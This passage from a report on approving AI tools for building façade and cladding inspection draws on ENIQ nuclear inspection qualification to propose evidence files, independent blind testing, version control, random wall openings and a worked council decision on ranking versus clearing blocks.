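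ENIQ accepts that operators can rarely make enough defective test pieces for a statistical proof. They can partly fill the gap with physical reasoning. For example, they can argue from how sound reflects that a probe able to find a small crack will also find a larger one of the same kind. An engineer can't easily make such an argument about a neural network, and ENIQ expects the case for an AI system to depend more on experiments. A façade tool therefore needs more test cases than an ordinary instrument.

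ENIQ is less convincing when it expects a frozen model to perform the same in real inspections as it did in the trial. That is plausible where the same kind of probe scans the same kind of weld. In building inspections, cameras, weather and materials vary far more, and the same street-view model, BMAT, scored much lower in Florida than in London. Freezing a model makes its test result meaningful, but the model may still perform differently on buildings unlike those in the test.

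### The evidence file

A buyer or regulator could adapt these systems by asking for one evidence file for each tool, version and role. The supplier would state the intended use and record where, when and with which cameras the training pictures were taken, who labelled them, and whether any show a building used in testing. A tester would supply the test results. All users would add to a list of known failures, including wall types the tool gets wrong and versions the supplier has withdrawn. If a supplier has many customers but an empty list, it probably isn't collecting complaints.

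The amount of evidence needed depends on the tool's role:

| Part of the file | Ranking buildings | Second check | Drafting a report | Clearing without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Date by which inspectors will visit every building | What the inspector records before seeing the output | Which notes and documents the draft may use | Exact wall types covered; an inspector visits all others |
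| Data history | Places, dates and cameras | Places, dates and cameras | Editions of codes and laws | Full list, with an independent search for test buildings in the training data |
| Ground truth | Appraisals, with some walls opened to check them | Close-up checks by a second inspector | Notes with planted gaps and errors | Opened walls and laboratory tests |
| Rare-defect results | Score for each serious type | Score for each type, and false alarms per building | At least 29 planted omissions of each serious kind, all reported | Enough cases of each serious type to meet the limit on unsafe cleared buildings |
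| External validation | One new area | Buildings like the buyer's | Notes from assessors who did not help develop the tool | Several new areas, periods and cameras; the worst result counts |
| Inspector trial | Not needed | Same inspectors with and without the tool | Same assessors with and without the tool | Shadow trial against competent inspectors, with checks where neither found anything |
| Known failures | Wall types that rank too low | Defects that inspectors also tend to miss | Omissions and unsupported statements | Every confirmed miss, with its cause |

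The 29 planted omissions would show only that a drafting tool reports at least 90% of omissions of that kind. Planting more takes little work, so a large landlord should ask for hundreds. For a tool that clears walls as safe, the number of test cases needed depends on how common unsafe walls are, so it has to be worked out for each use.

A gap in the file should restrict the tool's role. RICS lets a firm record that nobody has tested a system, but a tool with no external validation on file should not be used to clear a building, however well it did on the supplier's own photographs.

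### Who should run the tests

Suppliers know their tools best, but they also have the strongest reason to overstate their performance. Celotex, which made insulation used on Grenfell Tower, ran its misleading fire test at the Building Research Establishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the laboratory had sometimes put retaining customers ahead of rigour. It also criticised the British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products, for being similarly willing to accommodate customers. Both bodies earned fees from companies whose products they assessed.

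Building control had the same conflict of interest when companies could choose their own inspectors. Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator* lists it among the flaws covered in a House of Lords committee's December 2025 report.

ENIQ allows three kinds of qualification body: an outside organisation, a permanent independent unit within the operator's company, and a panel formed for one job. An in-house unit can work at a nuclear plant because a missed crack could cost the operator a great deal, but a landlord may save money for years by not finding a defect. Someone independent of both the supplier and the owner should therefore test any tool that clears buildings.

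Who pays the tester matters too. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the tester and charge every supplier the same fee in advance, whether or not the tool passes. The tester should not be allowed to sell advice on how to pass, and should publish failures as well as passes. If failures are not published, a supplier could go to several testers and show only the best result. An inadequate tool with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

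The test cases must also stay secret. ENIQ has the qualification body lock away the pieces for blind trials, hide their identification marks and have someone watch the whole trial. No trial data may leave the site, and ENIQ warns testers about equipment that has a memory. Many AI tools run on the supplier's servers, so testing them there would give the supplier the test photographs. The tester should either run the tool on its own computers or use the photographs for only one test. The second option would mean replacing 299 opened walls at £5,000 each, a total of about £1.5 million, which is a strong reason to insist on the first.

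Independent testing takes up the time of engineers whom owners need to appraise walls, so it makes sense to reserve it for tools that clear buildings as safe. A council can test a ranking tool itself by checking, over the first hundred visits, whether the flagged blocks are unsafe more often than the rest.

### After a tool is accepted

Under ENIQ's system, a certificate for a procedure or equipment can last indefinitely, as long as nothing relevant changes. The operator can correct the wording of a procedure without a new assessment, but every technical change goes back to the qualification body. ENIQ also describes how a model might keep learning. The supplier freezes the accepted copy and trains a second copy on new inspection data, but nobody uses the second copy's answers until it has qualified.

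A supplier could change a building tool's underlying language model, its threshold or the way it shrinks photographs, and the buyer may not notice. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes and to keep the accepted version available long enough for the buyer to test the next one.

Anyone retesting an updated tool should compare it with the old version case by case as well as by overall score. Suppose both versions find 95 of the same 100 unsafe walls, but the old one misses five walls with foam under render and the new one misses five with metal panels. The sensitivity is unchanged, but people living behind metal panels are now at greater risk.

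If the tool clears buildings, someone also has to keep opening walls in a random sample of them. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of cleared buildings are unsafe, engineers would have to open walls in 598 and find none unsafe. If 0.5% were unsafe, the chance of finding none in 598 would be just under 5% (0.995⁵⁹⁸). Few landlords could do this alone, but 20 landlords using the same version of the tool could each check 30 buildings and pool the results.

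A smaller sample still gives some protection against a serious failure. If 5% of the cleared buildings were unsafe, opening up 60 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe building. If 1% were unsafe, the chance would be only 45%.

False alarms can provide an earlier and cheaper warning. Sound components greatly outnumber defective ones, so ENIQ expects poor performance on unfamiliar data to show up first as more false calls. A housing association could track the share of blocks flagged each month and investigate a sudden rise. This would not reveal every problem, because a model might classify a new combustible panel as brick with high confidence and raise no alarm.

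In Singapore, anyone with a duty to report a fallen part of a façade must telephone the Building and Construction Authority within six hours of learning about it and send a written report within 24. In England, the Building Safety Regulator already collects occurrence reports about serious risks in high-rise residential buildings. It could also ask for the name and version of any AI tool that had examined the part that failed. Other owners using the same version could then check their own buildings.

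The buyer should also agree in advance what would make it suspend the tool:

- The supplier changes the version without telling the buyer.
- A contractor finds a serious defect that the tool missed in a usable photograph.
- Random openings uncover more unsafe walls than the accepted error rate would explain.
- The share of flagged buildings moves well outside the range in the tests.

BCA can revoke its approval of accredited drones by written notice. Withdrawing a tool that clears buildings would be harder, because every building it had cleared would need to go back in the queue for inspection. The owner can return them to the queue only if each building's record shows which version of the tool cleared it.

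### How strict to be

The first argument for lighter approval is that delay can cause harm. According to the Lords committee's report, as summarised by Designing Buildings, the Building Safety Regulator has sometimes taken more than nine months to approve projects, which has delayed safety work and left residents at risk. The regulator aims to answer simple applications to repair buildings within 12 weeks by March 2027. Similar delays in approving useful AI tools could leave unsafe buildings undetected. Software also changes quickly, so a regulator that took a year might approve a version that the supplier had already replaced. High testing costs would also favour large suppliers.

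Learning by supervised use has some official support. HSE has trialled a regulatory sandbox for construction safety products, in which companies and regulators explore new technology together. It is considering a similar innovation hub with industry.

Supporters of strict approval answer that wrongly clearing a building is harder to reverse than a delay, because nobody is due to inspect the building again. Suppliers would also have an incentive to advertise a tool approved only for ranking as simply "approved". An owner facing a 12-month deadline to assess a wall might not ask what the approval covered.

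This disagreement depends largely on whether limited approvals stay limited in practice. If councils do visit the blocks that a tool ranks low, a weak ranking tool does modest harm, and a year's delay in approving it is hard to justify. If the visits stop when the money runs out, the strict side is right. A regulator could find out by approving a few tools for ranking, then checking two years later how many of the low-ranked blocks had been visited. Until someone has done this, it is safer to approve ranking tools quickly but with an enforceable deadline for visiting every block, and to demand much stronger evidence for clearance.

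### A worked decision

Suppose a council has 1,000 medium-rise blocks, expects 70 of them to have unsafe cladding, and can inspect 250 a year. A supplier offers a screener that uses street photographs and planning records. The evidence file covers 120 unsafe blocks whose walls contractors opened during repairs, and 300 sound blocks whose walls engineers opened for appraisals. None of these 420 blocks is in a town whose data the supplier used for training.

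| Unsafe cladding | Blocks tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Metal composite panels | 60 | 59 |
| Foam under render | 40 | 38 |
| Combustible panels between windows | 20 | 11 |
| Total | 120 | 108 |

The tool also flags 30 of the 300 sound blocks, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In the council's area it would flag about 63 of the 70 unsafe blocks and 93 of the 930 sound ones, or 156 in all.

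The screener does well at ranking blocks for inspection. If inspectors spent the first year's 250 visits on all 156 flagged blocks and 94 unflagged blocks chosen at random, they would find about 64 unsafe blocks. Visiting 250 blocks at random would find 17 or 18, and the council's present method, which starts with the tallest and newest blocks, is assumed to find 30. Under more pessimistic assumptions, with a sensitivity of 84% (roughly the lower 95% confidence limit) and a false-alarm rate of 14%, inspectors would still find about 59 unsafe blocks among 189 flagged ones.

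The screener is not accurate enough to clear blocks without inspection. It would clear 844 blocks, of which seven, or 0.8%, would be unsafe. This exceeds the 0.5% limit from the earlier cost example, in which a needless inspection costs £5,000 and a missed defect £1 million. Skipping inspections of the 837 sound blocks would save about £4.2 million, but the seven misses would cost £7 million.

The true figure could easily be worse. The unsafe blocks in the test came from repair sites, which probably supply the easier cases. The tool missed nearly half of the panels between windows. If blocks with such panels made up 30% of the council's unsafe blocks, instead of 17% as in the test, the tool's overall sensitivity would fall to about 84%.

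To stay within the 0.5% limit at the same specificity, the screener would need a sensitivity of 94%. The supplier could demonstrate this by testing it on 49 unsafe blocks with no misses, or on about 150 with four misses. Under the stricter limit of 1 in 2,000, which allows for gross disproportion, the screener would need a sensitivity of 99.4%, and the supplier would have to test it on about 500 unsafe blocks with no misses. More tests of the present version would not help, because it has already missed 12 unsafe blocks. The supplier would have to improve it first, especially on panels between windows.

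The council should start using the screener now to rank blocks, but not to clear them. If it waited a year for a better version, it would find about 30 unsafe blocks that year with its present method instead of 64, so about 34 would go unfound for roughly a year longer. By comparison, if it used the present version for clearance and nobody looked again at the seven missed blocks for 20 years, residents would live with 140 block-years of hidden risk.

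The council's written decision should name the screener's version and the person responsible, and commit the council to inspecting all 1,000 blocks within four years. The record for an unflagged block should read "not yet inspected", never "low risk". The 94 random visits in the first year also check the screener. If it works as well as it did in the test, they should find about one unsafe block, and the chance of finding three or more is about 3%. If they do find three or more, the council should stop using the ranking and investigate.
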